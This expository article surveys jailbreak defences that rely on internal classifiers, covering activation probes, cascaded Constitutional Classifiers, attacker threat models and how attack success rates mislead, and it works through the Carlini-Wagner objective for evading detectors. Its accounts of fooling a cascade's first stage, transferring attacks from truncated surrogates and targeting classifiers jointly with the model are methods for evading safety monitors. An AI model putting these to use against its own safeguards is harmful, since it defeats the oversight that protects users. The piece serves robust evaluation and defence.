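# Adaptive attacks on the classifiers inside jailbreak defences, and how to compare defences fairly

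## Jailbreak defences with a classifier inside, and what an attacker may know about it

A jailbreak is an input that leads a large language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before release, developers give them safety training, also known as alignment, so that they decline to help with, say, making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Jailbreaks get around that training by changing how the request reaches the model. In *SoK*, a survey of defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort the known methods into handwritten prompts, prompts optimised by a computer search, prompts generated by a second language model, disguised requests, and conversations that approach the harmful topic over several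 turns.

Safety training alone does not stop all jailbreaks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that present training methods are not robust enough, so developers add further layers of defence. Many of these layers contain a classifier, a program that scores how harmful its input looks. The system blocks when the score is above a threshold. An "internal classifier" is inside the defence, but it can be a separate program from the language model.

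An attacker who faces such a defence must get past both the model and the classifier. How strong the defence looks in a test therefore depends a good deal on whether the attacker tried to get past both.

### Where the classifier sits

The most familiar arrangement is a separate model that filters text. A filter on prompts can stop a request before the main model processes it, but may miss a request whose harm is well hidden. A filter on outputs can check the actual answer, but adds some delay. The AI company Anthropic used one of each in the first generation of its Constitutional Classifiers. Its researchers later found attacks that exploited this split, because some answers look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the prompt while the model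 is still writing. Separate filter models are expensive to run. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of each answer.

An activation probe avoids most of that cost. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at every layer, and these numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. In the simplest version, which averages over the prompt, the system blocks when

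σ( (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b ) > τ

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, w and b are weights that the developer fits on labelled examples, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra work is this short sum. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the overhead at roughly 0.1% of the main model's computation (an illustrative figure, since the real one is confidential) and found that their better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

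A few harmful tokens in a very long prompt hardly move the plain average, so both research groups tried rules that respond to the highest-scoring stretch of text. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed the probes that now screen for cyber misuse in Gemini.

The remaining kind of internal classifier is implicit in a safety-trained model rather than built as a separate part. The model sorts prompts into two classes by refusing some and answering others. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that alignment embeds a safety classifier in the model, and that an outsider with the weights can extract an approximation of it.

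Models refuse in a handful of stock phrases, so the first token of a reply may be enough to tell a refusal from an answer. If it is, the last activation vector of the final layer determines the classification, because it determines that token. The earlier layers build up this vector step by step, so the prompts a model refuses should be separated from those it answers somewhere in the activations. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured this separation in five open-weight chat models and found that it peaked at intermediate layers and then declined, which suggests that the models classify prompts before the last layer.

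They then cut each model off after some number of layers, attached a simple linear classifier, and trained it to predict whether the full model would refuse. With as little as the first 20% of the model, the predictions reached an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) above 80%. A more telling test used an automated search to alter inputs so that they fooled a truncated model made from half of Llama 2. Those inputs also fooled the full model 70% of the time, while the same search aimed directly at the full model succeeded 22% of the time.

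The surrogate matched the model more easily on ordinary prompts than on prompts an attacker had altered. On altered prompts, agreement levelled off only once the surrogate contained about half the model's layers, so a small surrogate can match the model well on ordinary prompts but poorly under attack. The method also requires access to the weights, and the models tested had fewer than ten billion parameters. The experiments counted an attack as successful if the model complied instead of refusing, without checking whether the answer was harmful. Finally, a working approximation does not prove that the model contains a distinct classifier, and "embedded classifier" may just be a convenient description of refusal behaviour.

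*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) offers some theoretical support for this picture. It contains a theorem that, for a certain class of alignment methods, a simple Bayesian classifier derived from the aligned model labels every prompt correctly as safe or harmful. But the theorem applies to the parameters that training would reach at its optimum, so it gives a reason to expect separation without guaranteeing that any released model separates safe prompts from harmful ones correctly.

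### One harmful request, start to finish

If someone asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, the production system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe uses a linear probe to score the model's activations as it processes the exchange. If the score is low, the classifiers take no further action. If it is high, the exchange goes to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier and stops the response only if the combined score is also high. The first stage's threshold can be low because a false alarm there uses a little more computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal. In an earlier version of this cascade, about a tenth of all traffic went on to the second stage.

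Meanwhile the model may simply refuse, as its training intends. If it starts to answer instead, the scoring continues while the answer appears.

The attacker gets nothing if the model refuses. The attacker also gets nothing if the model complies and the classifier fires, since the user then sees a standard refusal in place of the answer. That leaves one combination. Wang and colleagues write it as a conjunction:

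Assess(X) = allow ∧ Judge(R, G) = true

Here X is whatever the defence inspects (the prompt, the activations or the output), R is the model's response and G is the harmful goal. In words, the classifier must not fire *and* the model must produce the harmful content. They also propose a separate measure for the first condition, the share of jailbreak attempts that the guardrail lets through. This is useful to report because the model can still refuse a prompt that the guardrail lets through.

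In a cascade, the classifier can fail to fire because the weak first stage passes the prompt or because the strong second stage does, and the first is easier for an attacker to bring about. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can make the first stage confident that a prompt is safe will never face the second. Where a defence has a separate classifier, an attacker must both get the model to comply and keep the classifier from firing. If the only classifier is the model's own tendency to refuse, these two conditions are the same.

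The two conditions can also conflict, because a disguise that hides a request from a classifier may make it harder for the model to give a good answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy was 74.2% on the plain questions, 49% under one disguising attack and 32.3% under another. The drop only partly reassured them, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

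### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can touch

Any claim that a defence is robust means that it is robust against a particular kind of attacker. The threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have.

For knowledge, the standard scale comes from image recognition, where researchers had built detectors to catch pictures that someone had subtly altered to fool a neural network. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors against three attackers:

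- The zero-knowledge attacker builds an attack on the unprotected model and is unaware that a detector exists.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters as well, and can try to evade the model and the detector together.

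The scale applies to jailbreaks with little change, with the internal classifier in the detector's place. A defence that fails against the zero-knowledge attacker also fails against the others, who can use the same attack. If the perfect-knowledge attacker cannot get through, the limited-knowledge attacker cannot either, provided the perfect-knowledge attack was as strong as possible. Neither inference works in reverse. Carlini and Wagner think any defence should trivially catch the zero-knowledge attacker, yet a great many published success rates come from this attacker.

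An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it. An attacker with white-box access has the system's weights and internal states, while one with black-box access sees only its responses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who has the architecture but not the parameters. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access by whether the attacker receives the model's numerical scores for possible outputs or only the finished text.

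An attacker's knowledge of a defence does not always match their access to it. Someone who has read the paper describing a defence may know its design in detail but have only a chat window to work with. Access can also differ between the parts of one system. For example, an open-weight model is white-box to everyone, but the filter that a company runs in front of it is not.

Sources differ on how adaptive attacks relate to white-box access. NIST, in the part of its taxonomy on predictive AI, classes adaptive attacks as white-box because the attacker's knowledge of the defence is part of the definition. Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks that search through text and need no gradients, so the attacker needs no view into the model. The label "white-box" or "black-box" in a paper therefore does not establish whether the attack took the classifier into account.

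### Kinds of attack

A non-adaptive attack takes no account of the defence under test. Typically, it reuses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that worked on an earlier model. Nasr and colleagues complain that much of the literature evaluates defences this way, or runs a general-purpose attack algorithm with little compute and without adapting it to the defence.

Some general-purpose algorithms adjust to the target's responses. In one of the methods in the survey by Wang and colleagues, a language model repeatedly writes a prompt, observes the target's reply and revises the prompt. This is an *adapting* attack, meaning that the procedure adjusts itself but no human has redesigned it for the defence in question. When it runs against the whole defended system, it can use blocks as feedback, and the search may get past the classifier by trial and error. When it runs against the bare model and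 the tester replays the resulting prompts on the defended system, the classifier has had no influence on those prompts.

An attack is *adaptive* if the attacker designs it after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how the defence works. An adaptive attack is classifier-targeted if it aims to get past the internal classifier as well as make the model comply, for instance by optimising a single objective that combines both aims. An adaptive attack need not be classifier-targeted, since the attacker might work around the extra instructions a defence gives the model but ignore its classifier.

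A skilled attacker can still produce a non-adaptive attack. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested their probes partly on about 2,500 prompts from human red-teamers (people whom a developer invites to attack its system). These prompts had drawn harmful responses from a model, but the red-teamers had been attacking different models and knew nothing about the probes, so their attack was non-adaptive with respect to the probes. The researchers acknowledge this and add that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating.

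"Targeted" has an older meaning that can mislead. In image research, a targeted attack aims for a wrong label that the attacker has chosen, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner use the word in that sense. An attacker can mount a targeted attack on an image classifier without knowing about the detector used alongside it.

### What the percentages count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack succeeds. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a classifier flags as harmful. The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker.

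Each of these numbers depends on how it is measured. A lower threshold flags more attacks but also more innocent users, and a system that blocks everything has an ASR of zero, so an ASR is of little use without a false positive rate. In their first comparison, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. When they ran their final system in shadow deployment, it flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers.

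Their judge is a set of language models with a marking scheme for each question. A response counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many of the criteria as a response from an unprotected model. This is far more demanding than the judge in Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, which checks only whether the model complied and so could count a vague or useless answer as a successful attack when the marking scheme would not. Judges that are language models can also be attacked, and may then label harmful answers as safe.

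Evaluations also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Finding one is much harder than getting one answer to one question. The attack budget (the queries, computation, money or human hours that the attacker may use) also affects how demanding a test is. Red-teamers worked for more than 1,700 hours on the systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested, a much larger effort than replaying a list of prompts in an afternoon.

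Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, largely following each original paper's evaluation procedure, and caution that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences. Suppose defence A has an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% and defence B has an ASR of 20%. The 5% might come from old prompts that were not written to evade A's classifier, and the 20% from weeks of work by someone who designed an attack around B's. In that case, the lower ASR would not show that A is stronger.

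## What an attack success rate says about a defence: the formal argument

An attack success rate measures how often one attack succeeded against one defence. Someone choosing between defences wants to know how often the best attack a real adversary could mount would succeed against each, and the measured rate is only a lower bound on that.

### A floor, and an unknown distance above it

Fix a threat model, and let A stand for all the attacks it allows. Write s(D, a, x) = 1 if attack a extracts a harmful answer to request x from defence D, and 0 if it fails. The success rate of a single attack is an average over requests:

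ASR(D, a) = meanₓ s(D, a, x)

An attacker who may pick anything in A will use whatever works on the request at hand. The defence's true vulnerability is therefore

V(D) = meanₓ [ maxₐ s(D, a, x) ]

where a ranges over the whole of A. A maximum is never smaller than any of the values it ranges over, so ASR(D, a) ≤ V(D) whichever attack the tester chose. A test that succeeds on 30% of requests shows that the defence is at least 30% vulnerable on those requests. A test that succeeds on none of them shows only that this attack failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same asymmetry from the other side: an attacker has to find one way through, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

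Nobody can compute V(D) for a language model, since A contains every text that the attacker could type. Researchers met the same problem earlier with image classifiers, where the attacks are small changes to a picture. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave a name to the difference between the true risk and the risk that a particular attack reveals. They call it the defence's *obscurity* to that attack:

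obscurity(D, a) = V(D) − ASR(D, a)

A defence can have a low attack success rate either because few successful attacks exist or because many exist and the tester's attack does not find them, and we cannot tell which from the rate alone.

A larger test set does not close the gap between the measured success rate and V(D). In ordinary machine learning, the error on fresh test data is an unbiased estimate of the error in use, so more data brings the estimate closer to the truth. Uesato and colleagues point out that error measured with a particular attack is biased, always in the defence's favour. Testing with ten thousand old jailbreak prompts instead of a hundred would estimate the lower bound more precisely, but would not bring it closer to V(D).

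For two defences A and B, each tested with its own attack, the difference in true vulnerability is

V(A) − V(B) = [ASR(A) − ASR(B)] + [obscurity(A) − obscurity(B)]

Testers know the first bracket but not the second. In the earlier example of 5% against 20%, the first bracket is −15 points, so B is the stronger defence if A's obscurity exceeds B's by more than 15 points.

Uesato and colleagues found that stronger attacks reversed the ranking of two defences on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. PixelDefend, which cleans up a picture before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation, while adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures, kept 47%. Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend's accuracy fell below 10%, while adversarial training's stayed near 47%. Even this doesn't quite prove that adversarial training is better,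 because a still stronger attack might lower its accuracy too.

Testers don't know how large the obscurity is, but they can still reason about it. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would find successful attacks if there were any. Evaluations often fail this check when testers build attacks on the original model and replay them on the defended one. The defended model will look robust if its weaknesses differ from the original's, however many it has. Replaying jailbreak prompts found on an unprotected chatbot has the same flaw.

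Some patterns in the results can also be signs that a defence may be weaker than it appears in the test. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. If they do worse, Athalye and colleagues take this as a sign that the white-box attack got stuck. It is a similar sign if a much larger allowance brings no more successes.

### Two factors, and a reversal

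Since an attack has to get past both the model and any separate internal classifier, its success rate is the product of two probabilities:

ASR = P(model complies) × P(classifier passes, given compliance)

The condition "given compliance" matters because the overall compliance rate and the share of all prompts that the classifier passes do not together determine the ASR. Suppose that a model complies with 50 of 100 attack prompts and that its classifier also passes 50 of the 100. The ASR is 50% if these are the same 50 prompts and zero if they are the other 50. Multiplying the two overall rates would give 25%, which is wrong in both cases.

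The numbers in the next table are invented. Defences X and Y protect the same model with different classifiers. The first two rows show a non-adaptive attack, which replays the same list of old prompts against both defences. The last two rows show classifier-targeted attacks, one designed against X and the other against Y.

| Invented example | Model complies | Classifier passes, given compliance | ASR |
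|---|---|---|---|
| X, non-adaptive attack | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Y, non-adaptive attack | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| X, classifier-targeted attack | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Y, classifier-targeted attack | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Defence X looks four times as good as defence Y on the old prompts, but it lets through well over twice as many requests as Y under attacks aimed at the classifiers.

One possible explanation for these numbers is that X's developers trained its classifier on jailbreaks much like those in the test, so it learned their wording, which an attacker can easily change. Y's classifier may respond more to the content of the answer, so the attacker has to disguise that content, and the disguise often leads the model to refuse or lose track of the request. That would explain why compliance falls from 80% to 50%. Y's classifier also still catches half of the harmful answers. If compliance had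 stayed at 80%, Y's success rate would have been 40%.

The 4% and 16% correctly describe how the defences fare against someone who only copies old prompts, and a developer worried only about such people should prefer X. But they don't reliably rank the defences against attackers who know about the classifier. The 63% and 25% are also lower bounds. They show that an attacker can beat X at least 63% of the time, but they support preferring Y only if the attack on Y was about as strong as the attack on X.

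### The best attack for each request

Careful testers run several attacks and then combine the results. Athalye and colleagues, in their paper on breaking published image defences, recommend taking the best attack for each input and then averaging over the inputs. The more common practice, which can give a very different result, is to average each attack over all inputs and report the highest average.

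In another invented case, an attacker tries three attacks on ten harmful requests against a defence M. The first attack succeeds on requests 1 to 4, the second on 4 to 7, and the third on 7 to 9, so their success rates are 40%, 40% and 30%. An attacker limited to one of these attacks gets at most 40%, but an attacker who can try all three succeeds on nine of the ten requests, or 90%. Against another defence, N, all three attacks succeed on the same five requests, so the success rate is 50% for each attack and for the three combined. M is therefore stronger than N against each individual attack, but much weaker against an attacker who can use all three.

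The success rate of the best single attack can understate the combined rate of all attacks by nearly 100 percentage points. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, considers n inputs and n attacks, each of which succeeds on a different single input. The best attack scores 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, while the combined rate is 100%. He calls the method of taking the best attack for each input "attack bundling". He objects to the usual long table of attacks and error rates because many low error rates make a defence look strong, even though one high rate is enough to show that it fails.

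The rule also settles which of two defences is stronger when each does better against a different attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing image classifiers, warns against conclusions of the form "A is more robust against one attack and B against another". It explains that the per-input optimum over all attacks gives each defence one figure, which testers can compare provided that both defences face the same threat model.

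In the example of X and Y, the old prompts may succeed on some requests where the classifier-targeted attack fails. The combined rate for X is then between 63% (if the old prompts add no successes) and 67% (if the two attacks never succeed on the same request). For Y it is between 25% and 41%. X's combined rate is higher than Y's in every case, but Y's range is wide enough that a report ought to give the combined figure.

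Bundling assumes that an attacker can try many attacks on one request. Goodfellow notes that this assumption may fail if a service bans accounts that appear to be experimenting, though an attacker with a private copy of the model can test attacks there and send only the one that works. He also notes that an attack chosen because it worked once against a randomised defence may fail the next time. This second caveat is weaker for jailbreaks, because an attacker who has received the harmful answer once has no need to repeat the attack.

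### What quantity the percentage estimates

All of this assumes that a published success rate measures what it appears to measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it often does not, and that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger are therefore unsupported.

Chouldechova and colleagues start from the statistical distinction between an *estimate*, the number a study produces, and an *estimand*, the quantity that number is meant to approximate. Suppose that in a drug trial 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages are estimates. Doctors care about the estimands, which are the survival rates among all the patients who might receive each treatment. If the trial had followed one group for two years and the other for three, it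 would be estimating two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other, and adding patients would not make the comparison meaningful. Chouldechova and colleagues find the same kind of mismatch in well-known jailbreak research.

To say what a success rate is an estimate of, they define a *probabilistic threat model* with three components:

- a success criterion s, which gives the correct verdict on whether a response to a harmful request is the kind of behaviour that the developer wants to prevent;
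- a distribution over harmful requests, meaning the requests that matter and how often each occurs;
- the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's information, resources and constraints.

The estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds, according to s, on a request drawn from that distribution under those conditions. In practice, testers have access to neither s nor the distribution, so they use a judge in place of s and a list of prompts in place of the distribution.

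Two requirements follow, and meeting both is enough for a meaningful comparison. The two estimands must be worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and each success rate must measure its estimand well (*measurement validity*).

Most of their cases compare attack methods, but the framework also applies to comparing defences. The attacker's knowledge of the internal classifier is one of the conditions that define what a success rate measures. A non-adaptive attack on defence X and a classifier-targeted attack on defence Y therefore estimate different quantities, just as two-year and three-year survival rates are different quantities.

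A comparison of two defences can be coherent even if they face different attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Their example is a test for toxic speech in Canada, which needs one definition of toxicity but different test materials in English and French. Similarly, the attack that best evades X's classifier may be useless against Y's. Two different attacks can measure the same estimand if each is an honest attempt to achieve the most that an attacker with a given knowledge and budget could. Sending the same prompts to both defences makes the procedure identical, but it may seriously test only one of the classifiers.

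### Repeated tries

The estimand also depends on how the tester combines several tries at one request. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can meet a refusal on one try and get an answer on the next. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a defence stops 99% of attempts (p = 1%) and the attacker can make K = 50 independent attempts at each request, the defence fails on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, of requests.

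A second defence with p = 0.1%, a tenth of the first defence's, would have an attack success rate of about 39.4% if tested with 500 tries per request. Two papers could therefore report almost the same attack success rate for defences whose p differs tenfold, and a reader who did not check the number of tries would think the defences were equally good.

Comparing defences at the same number of tries is not always enough either, because an average doesn't show how the successes are spread over requests. One defence might always fail on 5% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 1% chance of failing on each try, independently, whatever the request. With one try per request, the first has an ASR of 5% and the second 1%. With fifty tries, the first still has an ASR of 5%, but the second has 39.5%.

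Chouldechova and colleagues describe several rules for combining tries that appear in the literature, all under the name of attack success rate. They also propose names to keep them apart:

| Name | What the rate gives |
|---|---|
| One-shot | The probability that a single response to a request is a success |
| Top 1 of K | The probability that at least one of K responses is a success |
| Top 1 of a set of attacks | The probability that at least one attack in the set works on a request |
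| Best 1 of a set of attacks | The success rate of the single attack in the set that does best overall |

"Top 1 of a set" is the per-request rule that Athalye and colleagues recommend, and "Best 1" is the highest average, so Top 1 is never lower than Best 1. Both generally rise as the set grows. The results also depend on whether the attacker tuned the attacks on the same requests the tester scores or on separate ones. Papers use these terms inconsistently, with "Top-1" referring to different rules in different papers, and their code often omits the calculation.

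Their main example is a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. It tested two attacks on the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The new method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the prompt alone and varies the settings that control the model's random choices. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is an automated search for a string of characters to add to the prompt. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But for each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of these 392. GCG ran for 500 steps and then got a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search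 had worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues then separated the effect of the sampling settings from the effect of repeated tries by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 prompts at every setting. The one-shot rate stayed at around 20% at all but the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with randomness. More random sampling made some requests less likely to succeed, but it moved many others from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance per try adds up quickly over 49 tries. On the smaller 7-billion-parameter chat model, the one-shot rate also rose noticeably, so the settings can affect single tries too.

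A second case is a study by Chu and colleagues of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, which gave each method about fifty tries per request but gave the plain, undisguised requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests fifty tries on the 7-billion-parameter model, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on Llama 2, and many of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they are close enough to suggest that much of the jailbreaks' success came from repeated tries rather than ingenuity.

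### When the test measures something else

Measurements can be poor even when both estimands are coherent. The 160 requests in the study by Chu and colleagues were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, yet the models answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak, and more than 80% in a few categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judge that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy and answering two clearly would not. They consider the other seven borderline, mostly because these ask whether the model *can* do something rather than asking it to do it.

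This somewhat weakens the paper's 83% as a measure of how easily a safe model can be made to comply, since the experiment used the same 160 requests. It does not make the original comparison valid, because the jailbreaks were tested on those requests too. When defences are compared, harmless requests in the list count against a system that correctly answers them and favour one that blocks too much.

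Judges can also distort a comparison. In one of the paper's worked examples, two systems with a true attack success rate of 50% appear to have rates of 46% and 60%, only because the judge makes different errors on each. The paper adds that comparisons between kinds of harm need care, because it may simply be harder to get answers to requests about one kind than about another.

Testers can rarely correct these faults afterwards unless they kept detailed records of each attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their case study because the existing data were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

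Their criticism applies to comparisons of attack success rates. It does not apply to the older use of red-teaming, in which someone looks for an example of failure and reports it, because one real jailbreak proves that a defence can fail, whatever the sampling rule.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

No test reaches the worst case, so a mathematical result that does would be useful. Two results are closely related to this problem, but neither yields a ranking of jailbreak defences.

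The first comes from image classification, where a detector is a classifier that can also reject a picture as suspicious instead of naming its content. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered pictures is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than many researchers had expected. If a detector is robust against changes up to a distance ε, one can construct from it a classifier that never rejects and is equally robust against changes up to ε/2.

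Suppose the clean picture is x and an attacker has moved it by at most ε/2, to x′. The construction runs the detector on x′ and uses the label if the detector gives one. If the detector rejects x′, the construction searches for any picture within ε/2 of x′ that the detector accepts, and uses the label it gives there.

At least one such picture exists, because the clean x is within ε/2 of x′ and a robust detector accepts clean pictures. The search may find a different picture first, but that picture is also within ε/2 of x′, so it is at most ε from x. By assumption, the detector either rejects a picture that close to x or labels it correctly. It did not reject this one, so the label is correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

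Tramèr uses the theorem to check claims without running any attack. He took 14 published detectors and worked out what classifier each one's results implied. In 12 cases, that classifier would have been far more robust than any known. One paper, for instance, claimed 75% robust accuracy for its CIFAR-10 detector at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. None of these papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that the great majority tested their detectors on fixed attacks and treated the result as if it covered all attacks, although the success rate of a fixed attack is only a lower bound on the worst case.

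This is a reason to doubt the claims, but it doesn't refute them. The constructed classifier has to search every picture within a certain distance of its input, which is impractically slow for a neural network, and unlimited computation might make classifiers more robust. Tramèr doubts that it would, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power.

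A larger obstacle for jailbreaks is that the proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality (going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly). Tramèr mentions that even stickers placed on an image don't meet this condition under the usual measure of their size. A jailbreak can replace every word of a request and keep its purpose, and no accepted distance between prompts captures that. The theorem therefore gives no numerical result for a jailbreak classifier. It still gives a reason to doubt that recognising attacks must be easy where resisting them is hard.

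### No finite set of guardrails is complete

The second result, from Vassilev (2025), is directly about language models. NIST, where Vassilev works, summarised it in a June 2026 release as showing that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in May 2026.

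The proof treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement when it can verify a proof of that statement. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless sentences, but only finitely many programs up to a given length n. So some forbidden prompts can be output only by programs longer than n.

Suppose the checker could verify a statement of this kind. Then a small program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof, and output the corresponding prompt. The program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This contradiction means that some truths about forbidden prompts can never be verified by the checker. A companion theorem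 is meant to cover real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length.

Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompt will evade it, but this step is less secure than the argument before it. The unverifiable statements are about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving any such statement. A filter that blocks every prompt has no jailbreaks, so the conclusion requires, at minimum, a system that still answers ordinary requests. Vassilev also gives an informal argument that does not depend on Gödel and may be more persuasive: human language offers practically unlimited ways to hide an intention, and guardrails are finite.

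Even if one accepts the conclusion in full, it establishes only that a successful prompt exists, not how hard that prompt is to find. Vassilev stresses that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find one, and that adding newly discovered attacks to the policy makes their work harder. His goal in the NIST release is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can spend.

If an attacker with unlimited resources can always find some prompt that works, the worst case doesn't distinguish a defence that takes an afternoon to break from one that takes a year, so a comparison of defences has to measure something else. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) makes a related objection to worst-case accuracy for image classifiers. A defence that eliminates most of the successful attacks around every input, but leaves a few around each, scores 0%, the same as no defence. The paper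 also rejects going back to weaker attacks and treating surviving them as evidence that few successful attacks remain.

A better remedy is to include the attack budget in the threat model and report the worst case over all attacks within that budget. Athalye and colleagues would object to some versions of this. They argue that artificially limiting an attacker's computation is meaningless, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. This is true for an attacker with a private copy of the system, who can easily run a few thousand more steps, but less clearly so for a chatbot on a company's servers, where the provider can see every attempt and may close the attacker's account. The budget has to be based on the resources real attackers have, not on when the tester stopped.

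Vulnerability is then a curve that rises with the attacker's budget, and the curves of two defences can cross. In the example above, the defence that always fails on 5% of requests is worse than the other at one try but better at fifty.

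## Experiments on image detectors: the same detector attacked with and without knowledge of it

One way to measure how much knowing about a detector helps an attacker is to attack it several times, changing only what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2017 for ten detectors from seven papers, using the zero-, limited- and perfect-knowledge attackers described earlier. They had to rebuild seven of the ten because the original researchers had not released their code.

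The experiments used MNIST, which holds 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Each attack tried to make the classifier give a particular wrong label while changing the picture as little as possible. The size of a change is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures (the square root of the sum of the squared differences at every pixel). A defence that forces attackers to make larger changes is useful even if every attack succeeds, because people start to notice large changes. The results therefore include the mean distance as well as the share of attacks that the detector caught.

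### The attack objective

The attack searches for an altered picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where x is the original picture. The first term keeps the two pictures close. The second is a loss that stays positive until the classifier gives the label t that the attacker wants. A classifier computes a raw score Zᵢ for every label i and picks the label with the highest, so the loss compares t with its best rival:

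ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

κ is the margin by which the score for t must exceed the score for every other class. With κ = 0, the classifier only just gets the picture wrong. A larger κ requires a larger change to the picture, but the result is more likely to fool other models too. The weight c balances the two terms, and the attack sets it by trying different values. If c is too small, the search barely alters the picture and the classifier still labels it correctly, but if c is too large, the distance term has almost no effect on the search.

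The zero-knowledge attacker runs this search on the classifier alone. For the perfect-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner joined the classifier and a separate detector into one function G, which acts like a classifier with one extra label, "adversarial". The ordinary labels keep their scores, and the extra label gets

G_adv(x) = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x)

where D(x) is the detector's score, positive when the detector judges that someone has altered the picture.

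Take a classifier with two labels and scores of 4 and 1. If the detector's score is +0.5, the "adversarial" label gets 1.5 × 4 = 6. That is the highest of the three, so the system flags the picture. If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra label gets 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is less than 4, and the picture passes with the first label. (This works as long as the highest ordinary score is positive.)

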